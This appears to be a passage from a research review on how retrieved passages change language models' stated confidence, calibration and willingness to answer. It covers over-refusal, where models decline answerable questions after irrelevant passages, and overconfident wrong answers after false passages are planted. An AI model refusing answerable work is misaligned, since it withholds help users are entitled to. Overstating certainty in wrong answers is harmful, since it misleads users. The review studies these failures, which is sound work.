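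They also noticed that AUROC tended to be higher where retrieval was more accurate. They take this as a sign of bias, since a measure of ranking should not depend on how many answers are right. But some of the loss in AUROC may occur because retrieval corrects the errors that are easiest to spot. The 523 PopQA answers that Contriever corrected had the highest closed-book uncertainty of any group in the table above. The errors that remain are harder to tell from right answers, even if the model's confidence in each of them has not changed. To separate the two causes, one would have to compute AUROC before and after retrieval on questions whose answers stayed right or stayed wrong.

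### Multiple-choice questions in medicine

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that confidence and accuracy on medical questions both varied widely with the model, the settings and the format of the prompt. The effect of prompt format is another reason to be careful with comparisons in which the instruction changed along with the passage.

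Multiple-choice questions avoid two of the difficulties with Soudani and colleagues' experiment. The model only picks an option, so its confidence is the probability of the option it ranks highest, and neither the length nor the phrasing of an answer can affect that probability.

Ozaki and colleagues report calibration as adaptive calibration error (ACE), a relative of ECE. If a model is nearly always confident, most of the groups in ECE are almost empty and a few hold everything. ACE instead ranks the answers by confidence and cuts the list into $R$ groups with equal numbers of answers, $G_1$ to $G_R$, then averages the gaps:

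$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \bigl| \text{acc}(G_r) - \text{conf}(G_r) \bigr|$$

The invented model from the earlier worked example gave 55 right answers at 0.90 confidence and 45 wrong ones at 0.80 after retrieval. When these are sorted by confidence into ten groups of ten, the four least confident groups are entirely wrong, each with a gap of 0.80. The next group is half right, with a gap of 0.35, and the last five are entirely right, each with a gap of 0.10. ACE is 0.405, close to the ECE of 0.415. Like ECE, ACE can rise because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same, so a worse score after unhelpful documents does not by itself show that a model became more confident.

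### Newer models

Llama2 is more than three years old, and models have since had far more training on long prompts and on answering from documents. Two papers from 2026 test parts of the question on more recent systems, but neither repeats Soudani and colleagues' comparison of an irrelevant passage with no passage.

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) looks only at relevant passages, using Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-80B. It takes questions that a model answers correctly both with and without the passages, and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. This average is the logarithm of the geometric mean in the first section. If passages raised confidence automatically, the effect should be easiest to see here, because the evidence is good and the answer is right.

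| Question set | Models with a significant rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | all three |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) | all three |
| PopQA | Llama4 only |
| NQ | none |

Confidence rose significantly in seven of the twelve tests, which the paper summarises as relevant documents helping to increase confidence. In one of the other five, Llama4 on NQ, the test statistic was −2.85, which means that confidence tended to fall. The paper used a one-sided test, which can detect only rises. A two-sided test would probably have counted this as a significant fall.

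The results also differ from the older experiment in which question set showed the larger effect. When Llama2 answered correctly both with and without a gold passage, the passage cut its predictive entropy on PopQA from 1.24 to 0.34 but barely changed it on TriviaQA, from 0.731 to 0.724. The newer models gained confidence on TriviaQA and mostly not on PopQA. This contrast is weak evidence, because a significance test is a poor measure of effect size and the two experiments used different prompts. Still, it makes it risky to assume that a current model's scores would shift as much as Llama2's did. The newer test left out wrong answers, so it cannot show whether newer models still become more confident in their errors.

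The other paper, *URAG* (2026), presents a benchmark for uncertainty in RAG and reports that extra documents can make models less certain. The experimenters took systems that already received ten retrieved documents per search and added ten more at random from the same database. Accuracy and certainty both dropped sharply for most of the RAG methods on DialFact, a test of checking claims made in conversation, and on another dataset, LCA. On ODEX, a set of programming tasks, the extra documents had little effect. *URAG* attributes this to the underlying model's knowledge, since the model already did well on those tasks without retrieved documents.

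On these tasks, certainty fell along with accuracy, as a user would want, so the measure gave some warning. But *URAG* compares noisy retrieval with ordinary retrieval, while Soudani and colleagues compare an irrelevant passage with no passage. Both results can hold for the same model. For example, Llama2's predictive entropy on PopQA, which is lower when the model is more certain, was 0.46 with Contriever's passage, 1.11 with a random one and 1.29 with none. The model was much less certain with a random passage than with a retrieved one, but still more certain than with no passage.

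## Does stated confidence rise with irrelevant, partial and false passages?

Stated confidence rose when Liu and colleagues added two irrelevant or partial passages to a gold passage. It stayed about the same when they added two false passages, even though calibration became much worse. Both results come from two open models with 8 billion parameters each, and the baseline was the gold passage alone. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, an irrelevant passage usually lowered stated confidence compared with closed-book answering.

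### Ordinary search results

Liu and colleagues first tested ordinary retrieval with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two models of similar size that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The questions came from NQ, from HotpotQA and Bamboogle (which require combining several facts) and from StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions). With each question, they gave the model three Wikipedia passages found by BM25 or Contriever, and asked it to reason step by step before giving an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

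Averaged over the four question sets, ECE was between 0.42 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. It was highest on Bamboogle (0.52 to 0.77) and lowest on StrategyQA (0.22 to 0.29), where a guess is right about half the time, leaving less room for overconfidence. AUROC averaged 0.47 to 0.67. It was 0.42 for Llama on HotpotQA with Contriever's passages, so Llama tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

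Prompt wording made little consistent difference. Liu and colleagues also tried a plain prompt and one that asked the model to state its confidence at every step, and average ECE never dropped below 0.40. The stepwise prompt cut Qwen's ECE with Contriever from 0.51 to 0.40, but it raised the DeepSeek Llama model's ECE with BM25 from 0.42 to 0.49.

Calibration was poor with retrieved passages but worse on average without them, so the poor calibration does not show that the passages inflated confidence. Retrieval lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on the three sets with open questions and hardly changed it on StrategyQA. But ECE can fall because more answers are right, and the comparison does not report average confidence, so we can't tell whether retrieval raised or lowered confidence.

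### Adding two bad passages to a good one

Liu and colleagues ran the controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model built on Llama. The baseline prompt contained one gold passage. Each of the other prompts added two bad passages of a single type, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for the test. The table gives the results averaged over the four question sets and the three possible positions of the gold passage.

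| Passages in the prompt | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | DeepSeek: ECE | DeepSeek: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold and two partial | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Gold and two false | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Liu and colleagues plot average confidence for NQ and Bamboogle but don't give the numbers. They write that confidence rose systematically when partial or irrelevant passages were added to the gold passage, and was similar with and without false passages. Irrelevant passages did modest damage. The DeepSeek model's ECE rose by only 0.013, and its whole drop in average AUROC came from Bamboogle, a small question set. Llama's losses were larger and appeared on all four sets.

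False passages harmed calibration far more. The paper reports that they raised ECE on NQ and Bamboogle by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model. These must be percentage points, since ECE roughly quadrupled on those sets in the paper's detailed results. Average confidence hardly changed, so accuracy most likely collapsed.

The order of the passages mattered more with false passages than with the other types. Llama's average AUROC was 0.43 when the gold passage came first and 0.60 when it came last. On NQ, the AUROC with the gold passage last was 0.71, slightly better than with the gold passage alone. In that case, Llama's confidence could therefore still separate right answers from wrong ones, but it was far too high, with an ECE of 0.47.

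The study's design limits what these results can show. The baseline prompt had one passage and the others had three, so the rise in confidence could come from the amount of text as easily as from its irrelevance. A prompt with three gold passages would help to separate the two. The averages also cover both right and wrong answers. Higher average confidence with a lower AUROC suggests that confidence in wrong answers moved closer to confidence in right ones, but the paper does not report mean confidence on wrong answers, which would show whether it did. Finally, a model wrote the passages to fit set categories, and real search results rarely fit such categories as neatly.

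### Rising without reason and failing to fall

The controlled test found two faults. The model became more confident when given irrelevant passages, which contained no new evidence, and it did not become less confident when given false passages, which contained evidence against its answer. Users see a confident wrong answer in both cases, but fixing one fault may not fix the other. For example, training a model to ignore irrelevant passages would not teach it to lower its confidence when two passages disagree.

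An unwarranted rise in stated confidence is a fault under every standard discussed earlier. A rise after a partial passage is harder to judge, because background information can legitimately make an answer somewhat more likely.

Whether level confidence is a fault depends on what the false passages say. On a yes-or-no question, two false passages must support the same wrong answer. Suppose that the model has no knowledge of its own and that each passage is independently right with probability $r$. After a single passage, confidence in its answer should be $r$. After two passages on one side and one on the other, the odds of the majority answer are

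$$\frac{r^2(1-r)}{(1-r)^2\,r} = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

which is again a probability of $r$. The odd passage out cancels one of the pair. If $r$ is 0.87, the model should be 87% confident in both cases, although in this experiment the majority is always wrong.

Open questions are different, because two false passages can contain different wrong answers. In the earlier *Simpsons* example, three passages gave three different planets. If the passages are equally reliable, there is no reason to prefer any of the three, and a model without other knowledge should put its confidence at one third or less. Llama gave 80%, so its confidence clearly did not fall as it should have. Averages over a whole question set also include cases where the false passages agree, so they overstate how unreasonable the model was.

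The high ECE also reflects how much misinformation the test included. For every question, two out of three passages were false, which would rarely happen in an ordinary Wikipedia search.

### What happens compared with no passage at all?

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) includes the closed-book comparison that the controlled test lacks. It asked two commercial models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, for answers and confidence on SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The models saw either no passage, the gold text or an altered version of it. For GSM8K, the gold text is an explanation of the solution. Each cell gives average stated confidence followed by accuracy.

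| | No text | Irrelevant | Incomplete | False | Gold | Gold and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.74 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.07 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.93 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.78 |
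| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.89 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.88 / 0.17 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.96 |

Irrelevant text, taken from the gold text for another question in the same set, lowered confidence in five of the six rows. On SciQ, GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy both fell by 0.14, so it was no more overconfident on average than before. Its ECE still rose from 0.18 to 0.26 because the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew within groups of answers with similar confidence. When Kim and colleagues instead took the irrelevant text from a question set in another field, confidence and accuracy stayed closer to their closed-book levels.

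These results don't necessarily contradict the rise that Liu and colleagues observed. A model given only irrelevant text may detect that the search failed, while a model that also has a gold passage can answer from it and may treat the extra text as support. The experiments also used different models, and no model was tested in both comparisons.

An appendix result from Liu and colleagues suggests that Llama-3.1-8B behaved like the GPT models when it had no gold passage. Its average ECE was 0.27 with only three irrelevant passages, compared with 0.54 closed-book. Irrelevant passages are unlikely to have corrected many answers, so the drop most likely reflects lower stated confidence. This explanation is uncertain because the prompts may have differed in more than their passages, and on StrategyQA ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.35.

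The incomplete texts in Kim and colleagues' experiment were missing about half their sentences. Confidence rose above the closed-book level in five of six rows, but accuracy rose in all six, usually by more than confidence did. Many of these texts must still have contained the answer or a strong hint, so they were not partial passages in the strict sense, and most of the extra confidence was justified.

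False text alone usually lowered confidence, but often by too little. On SciQ, GPT-3.5's confidence fell by 0.02 while its accuracy fell by 0.10. GPT-4o adjusted better, with both falling by about 0.05. Of the two models, only GPT-4o showed a significant drop in confidence. The worst case in the table was GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where a false explanation raised its confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy dropped from 8% to 2%. False reasoning may be especially persuasive in mathematics, where the model had little idea of the answer to begin with.

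Llama-3.1-8B was also badly calibrated on factual questions when all three passages were false, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.78. It was almost certainly overconfident throughout, in which case its average confidence was at least 78% and its accuracy at most 22%. Zhou, Medina and Chawla found a similar effect by measuring a model's internal uncertainty instead of asking it for a probability. When a misleading passage changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer from right to wrong, its internal uncertainty was lower than it had been for the right answer.

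The GPT models were about as confident with a mix of gold and false text as with gold text alone, which matches the Llama result. Unlike Llama's, their confidence was mostly justified, because their accuracy also stayed near its gold-only level. The proportion of false text probably explains the difference. Kim and colleagues added half as many false sentences as there were gold ones, and on SciQ even equal numbers did little harm, whereas Liu and colleagues set two false passages against one gold. When a model does side with the false text, its steady confidence gives the user no warning.

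### Does a confident model resist a false passage?

A model should be harder to mislead when it is confident in a right answer than when it is guessing. *ClashEval* (2024) measured how often supplied text misleads a confident model anyway, using questions on which either the model's own answer or the text was right.

| Model | Followed the text when only the model's answer was right | Followed the text when only the text was right |
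|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

All five models followed correct texts more often than wrong ones, so their own knowledge influenced their answers, much more in Claude Opus than in GPT-3.5. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the percentages are not estimates for current ones.

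In one set of conflicts, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that Llama followed contrary text more often when its earlier answer was wrong. It did so on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The paper had hypothesized the opposite, that a model would be overconfident in its wrong answers and so least likely to give them up. Its explanation for the result is that a model gives right answers where training has encoded a fact well, and well-encoded facts are harder to displace. However, being right is only a rough proxy for being confident, and Llama still gave up more than half of its right answers.

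Earlier evidence suggests an exception. *Task Matters* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which stronger models were more confident in their own wrong beliefs than in the external text that contradicted them. Such models would tend to keep a wrong answer when given a gold passage, just as they would keep a right answer when given a false one. If so, high closed-book confidence predicts that a model will keep its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

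The most direct test of stated confidence, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), used conversation instead of retrieval. Models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 while facing repeated attempts to persuade them out of their answers. Lower initial confidence predicted a change of answer, and confidence declined over several rounds before the change. But asking for a confidence score made the models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. Experiments that ask for an answer and a probability together, as Liu and colleagues' does, may therefore overstate how suggestible models are when they aren't asked for a probability.

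Resistance also depends on what else is in the prompt. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) reports that some studies find models favour what they learned in training, while others find they favour the text in the prompt. One study found that models readily accept a coherent text when it is the only evidence, but favour their own belief when the prompt contains evidence on both sides. So when a model's belief is right, a false passage may be more likely to mislead it alone than alongside a gold passage. When the belief is wrong, a single false passage that agrees with it could be enough to make the model dismiss the gold passage.

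### Do newer models voice doubt?

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models running as agents with search and other tools. A GPT-5 judge checked whether each final reply acknowledged any remaining uncertainty, and the study did not collect numerical confidence. It selected cases in which the model began with a confident wrong belief about a question from MoNaCo, whose questions take many steps of search and computation. When the final answer was also wrong, GPT-5 acknowledged uncertainty 1.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 13.9% and Qwen3.5-9B 16.7%.

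The models could express doubt when told to. After Sun and colleagues added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts, the rates rose to 60.7%, 60.8% and 44.9%, though GPT-5's accuracy score fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. By default, these agents seldom voiced doubt in their wrong answers, which resembles the finding that the smaller models' stated confidence did not fall. Sun and colleagues did not measure how often the same wrong answers came with a caveat in a closed-book setting, so their results cannot show whether what the agents read made them more certain.

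## When the passages lack the answer, do models answer or decline?

Token-level confidence and stated confidence both describe an answer the model has given. A third sign of confidence is whether the model answers at all. Readers can see this without asking for a number, and a model that guesses instead of saying "I don't know" gives them no warning.

A refusal depends on a threshold as well as on confidence. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and a refusal scores zero. A model with confidence $p$ should then answer if

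$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the threshold is 0.50. If it loses four times as many, the threshold is 0.80. Prompts seldom specify $\lambda$, but "you must answer" lowers the threshold and "say so if you are unsure" raises it. So if a model declines less often after it receives passages, its confidence may have risen or its threshold may have fallen, and a count of refusals cannot show which.

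### What makes a set of passages sufficient?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call passages sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in them. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not invent a link between them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another sentence puts Ali on a train from Paris to Marseille. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient unless they also help the reader choose between them.

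Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error is and why one might see it is highly relevant but insufficient.

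The definition does not require the passages to be true. An invented news item that gives Wembley as Manchester United's stadium is sufficient context for the question about their stadium. The label can therefore be used in a live system, where nobody has the correct answer to compare with, but a check for sufficiency will not catch a false passage.

To label thousands of cases, Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic rater. They gave it one worked example and told it to list the steps needed to answer the question, work through them, and then output 1 or 0. On 115 examples that people had labelled, the rater was right 93% of the time. Checking only whether the passages contained the correct answer was right 81% of the time. The rater's eight errors split evenly between the two labels, so they should not distort the overall shares much. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro was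 also one of the models tested, and it may tend to call passages sufficient when it can answer from them itself.

### How often did models answer without enough information?

The rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, which require combining two to four facts, even though each question comes with 20 supporting snippets. The share was about 56% on the development set of HotpotQA. It was only 22.6% on FreshQA, whose questions concern facts that change over time, because people had picked the source pages by hand.

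Joren and colleagues then tested four models with passages. Each cell gives the share of right answers with sufficient context, followed by the share with insufficient context.

| | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% / 41% | 83% / 50% | 68% / 49% |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 44% | 83% / 61% | 72% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% / 33% | 74% / 40% | 67% / 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 28% / 7% | 23% / 10% | 64% / 38% |

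The three larger models answered correctly in 35 to 62% of the cases with insufficient context. Some questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the passages supplied one fact and the model remembered the rest. Joren and colleagues think knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers, though some remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without the passages. A system that always declined when context was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers. In their *Sufficient Context* slides, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for combining the sufficient-context label with the model's own confidence.

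The models declined fewer questions when they had passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without passages and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident, but they infer this from the refusals and do not compare the models' confidence with and without passages.

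The drop may have other causes. Gemini's 100% matches the paper's closed-book result for FreshQA, where declining is sensible because a model without search cannot know what has changed since its training. The figures may also cover different questions. In the table above, Claude got about 64% of FreshQA right with passages, so it could have declined at most 36%. The 52% may therefore cover only the questions with insufficient context. The prompt is another possible cause, since it told the models to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", and did not mention declining.

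Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These figures also appear to cover different questions, since the paper's charts show closed-book results for a whole question set and separate sufficient from insufficient context only for the results with passages. This difference can explain only part of the rise. Even if every closed-book error had fallen on a question with insufficient context, the closed-book error rate on those questions would have been about 18% on Musique or HotpotQA and 45% on FreshQA.

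A smaller model, Mistral-7B, gave mixed results under better-matched instructions. Joren and colleagues tested it with and without passages, and both prompts told it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. On Musique, adding passages cut its refusals from 29.8% to 11.8%. Its wrong answers also fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%, because it got more questions right. Among the questions it did not get right, it declined 32% without passages and 17% with them. On HotpotQA, that share rose from 11% to 17% with passages.

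In Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled examples, 52 questions had insufficient context. All five models they tested declined to answer at least half of these, and wrong answers ranged from 15% for GPT-4o (8 questions) to 40% for Gemini 1.5 Pro (21 questions). These results do not fit their conclusion that models without sufficient context tend to answer wrongly more often than they decline.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

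These models all date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. More recent tests still show both kinds of error, but the rates differ greatly.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told twelve open models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They built many of these insufficient cases by removing or replacing one needed passage. For example, for the question "When was Parasite's director born?", they might keep the passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director but replace the passage that gives his birth year with one about the film's awards. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 insufficient cases, and declined to answer up to 29.7% of 300 sufficient ones.

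Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most cautious on the insufficient cases. It answered 40.0% of them and 81.7% of the sufficient ones. Because it was only about twice as likely to answer when the evidence was sufficient, an answer from Phi-4 is weak evidence that the passages support it. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. Among the Qwen3 models, the 0.6-billion-parameter model answered 53.7% of the insufficient cases, the 8-billion one 61.3% and the 32-billion one 48.7%. Some of these answers may have been right from memory, since the test measures only whether a model answered.

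Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, got nearly the opposite result a month earlier with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Setiawan gave the models five passages that ranked highly in a search but did not contain the answer, and told them to abstain if the context was not enough. The models answered at most 1% of the time.

Two differences between the experiments could explain why their results differ. Setiawan removed every gold passage, while Chen and colleagues often left part of the evidence in place, which makes it harder to notice that the answer is missing. Setiawan also required every reply to follow a form whose first field was either "answer" or "abstain", so the models had to choose before writing anything else. The form included this choice even when the instructions did not mention abstaining, and two of the three models still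 answered less than 4% of the time. Neither experiment varied the two factors separately.

The same instruction to abstain failed against false passages. Setiawan edited a gold passage to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer, and put it among four passages that did not contain the answer. The models still answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model and question set. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted name and only 3% were right. Setiawan counts every answer here as a failure, but the models were told to use only the context, which was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so a model that gave the planted name was following the prompt. When all five passages were gold, the instruction also reduced the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and slightly under half of the lost answers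 had been right.

Larger commercial models make both errors too. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that all their leading models could answer and altered the question or passage to introduce defects such as missing facts, contradictions and false premises. Models were supposed to answer despite slight defects, but decline and give the right reason if the defects were serious. With a single passage, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, declined for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, its score was 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These scores understate how often models declined, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure.

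In Muhamed and colleagues' single-passage test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined over 60% of those it should have answered. On Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled examples with sufficient context, it declined only 4.8%. Muhamed and colleagues' test used deliberately flawed passages and a prompt that offered a set of refusal codes, so the difference between the two rates shows how much a model's caution depends on the test. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a benchmark in Japanese and English, many models also gave plausible but unsupported answers when evidence was insufficient, while some declined questions they could have answered.

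Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. The judge in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as declining if it expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question, even if it never says "I don't know". *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, notes that most benchmarks treat refusal as all or nothing, and it puts replies that hedge in a separate category. A reply such as "The documents don't say, but it is probably Wembley" could count as a refusal in one study and a wrong answer in another.

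### What do ten irrelevant passages do?

Joren and colleagues worry mainly about models that answer when they should decline. Zhou and colleagues found that the reverse also happens. They write in the published abstract that models whose retrieved documents are all irrelevant tend to refuse questions "they could have answered correctly".

They tested two open models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 on English questions and Qwen2.5 on Chinese ones. For each question they drew 16 answers, first closed-book and then with different mixtures of gold and irrelevant passages. They sorted the questions by how reliably the model answered them closed-book, to distinguish sensible refusals from unnecessary ones. Many of the passages they labeled irrelevant would probably count as partial under this report's definitions.

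The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on RGB, a benchmark with English and Chinese versions. The entropy-based score is the rescaled entropy of the 16 answers. The two rows for stated confidence come from two of the four prompts tested.

| | English: closed-book | Ten irrelevant | One gold, nine irrelevant | Chinese: closed-book | Ten irrelevant | One gold, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
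| Agreement (entropy-based) | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.093 |
| Agreement (share of samples) | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Stated confidence, prompt A | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |
| Stated confidence, prompt B | 0.225 | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.204 | 0.165 | 0.412 |

In English, adding ten irrelevant passages more than doubled the entropy-based Brier score (lower is better). When confidence was instead measured as the share of matching answers, using the same 16 answers, the score rose only from 0.127 to 0.192. With one gold passage among nine irrelevant ones, the entropy-based score fell to 0.030, and ten more irrelevant passages raised it only to 0.033.

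When the models stated their confidence, all four prompts gave better Brier scores with only irrelevant passages than closed-book, in both languages. This is most likely because the models stated lower confidence when nothing in the prompt fitted the question, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A developer would therefore conclude that irrelevant passages damage calibration if they relied on agreement, but improve it if they asked the model for a probability.

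The Chinese results look milder. The entropy-based score barely changed, from 0.253 to 0.256, and one gold passage lowered it less than in English. But a Brier score can stay level even when calibration worsens, if accuracy changes at the same time.

### More refusals and worse calibration together

Zhou and colleagues also report how often Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer. Their percentages imply that the test, apparently the Chinese version of RGB, had 300 questions, and they correspond to the following counts.

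| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 120 | 172 | 8 |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 32 | 159 | 109 |
| One gold, nine irrelevant | 259 | 41 | 0 |

With ten irrelevant passages, Qwen declined 101 more questions, giving 88 fewer right answers and only 13 fewer wrong ones. The additional refusals therefore prevented few errors and eliminated most of the right answers.

Qwen declined questions that it could usually answer closed-book (54 of 152, or 36%) about as often as it declined the others (55 of 148, or 37%). It may have been reacting to the passages, which would be reasonable for a model that had to rely on them alone. But it still answered 191 questions, and 83% of those answers were wrong.

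Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of their calibration scores, so a model can refuse more often and also score as more overconfident. For example, it can decline a third of the questions and be overconfident about the rest.

The counts also affect how to interpret the flat Chinese scores. A naive forecast that gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy $a$ would get a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. Closed-book, Qwen was right on 41% of the questions it answered, so the naive forecast would score 0.242, close to the 0.250 from the share of matching answers. With irrelevant passages, accuracy among its answers was 17%, so the naive forecast would score 0.140, while the share of matching answers scored 0.261. If both sets of results cover the same answers, the share of matching answers went from about the same Brier score as the naive forecast to nearly twice that forecast's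 score, where higher is worse.

Counting refusals differently would reverse the result. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer given at zero confidence, it would add nothing to the Brier score. Over all 300 questions, the score for the share of matching answers would then fall from 0.243 closed-book to 0.166 with irrelevant passages, an apparent improvement. But this method gives Qwen credit for declining questions it could have answered. The original figure suits a reader who sees only the answers and wants to know how far to trust them. Muhamed and colleagues avoided the choice by scoring answers and refusals separately. All their models were poorly calibrated, but less so on refusals (ECE of 0.23 to 0.52) than on answers (0.41 to 0.58).

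Zhou and colleagues report that confidence fell when every passage was irrelevant, so the worse scores must mean that accuracy fell further. Soudani and colleagues found that agreement among samples rose after they added a random passage, but their samples included refusals, which may explain part of the difference.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Zhou and colleagues could find both more refusals and worse calibration in the same model because they left refusals out when measuring calibration. This does not explain why refusals rose in their experiment but fell in Joren and colleagues', since both teams counted refusals directly.

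The models' closed-book decline rates partly explain this difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every closed-book question, so its rate could only fall, while Qwen declined under 3%, so its rate had little room to fall. Mistral fits the same pattern. Its rate fell on Musique, where it had declined 29.8% of questions closed-book, and rose slightly on HotpotQA, where it had declined 7.6%.

The passages also differed. All of Zhou and colleagues' passages in the relevant condition lacked the answer. Joren and colleagues' overall figures mix sufficient and insufficient context, and even their insufficient passages often supplied part of what a question needed. A model may be more likely to attempt an answer when the passages supply part of it than when they supply none.

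The two studies' results are closer for wrong answers. Qwen answered 53% of all questions wrongly when given ten irrelevant passages, and Gemma answered 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient context. But Qwen had already answered 57% wrongly without any passages, so only Gemma's errors became more common.

Instructions may matter more than any of this. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B ten irrelevant passages, it declined 36% of questions. Setiawan tested the same model with five, and it declined over 99%, even when the instructions did not mention abstaining. The languages and question sets differed, and Setiawan ran a compressed copy of the model, though both experiments used passages that a search had ranked highly and that lacked the answer. But Setiawan's prompt told the model to use only the context and made "abstain" one of two permitted decisions. Under that prompt, declining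 a question the model could answer from memory is correct, while Zhou and colleagues would count the same reply as an unnecessary refusal.

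## Does web search make agents surer of their wrong answers?

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter chose the passages and the model read them once. A search agent decides when to search and what to search for, often over many steps, and can keep looking if the first results are poor. In the most direct test of such a system, a small model was surer of its wrong answers when it could search, and surer still after it was trained to search. Larger agents are often badly overconfident too, but few studies compare them with the same models without search.

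### BrowseComp and its successors

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test search agents. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check, and the agent must give its confidence in each answer. Calibration error was higher with browsing in the original paper, and Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) describe the same trend on 289 Chinese questions in *BrowseComp-ZH*. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose expected calibration error was 59% without search and 65% with it.

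| System | Search | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 23.2% | 59% | 82% |
| DeepSeek, "Deep Think" mode | yes | 7.6% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 8.7% | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek, standard mode | yes | 4.8% | 66% | 71% |
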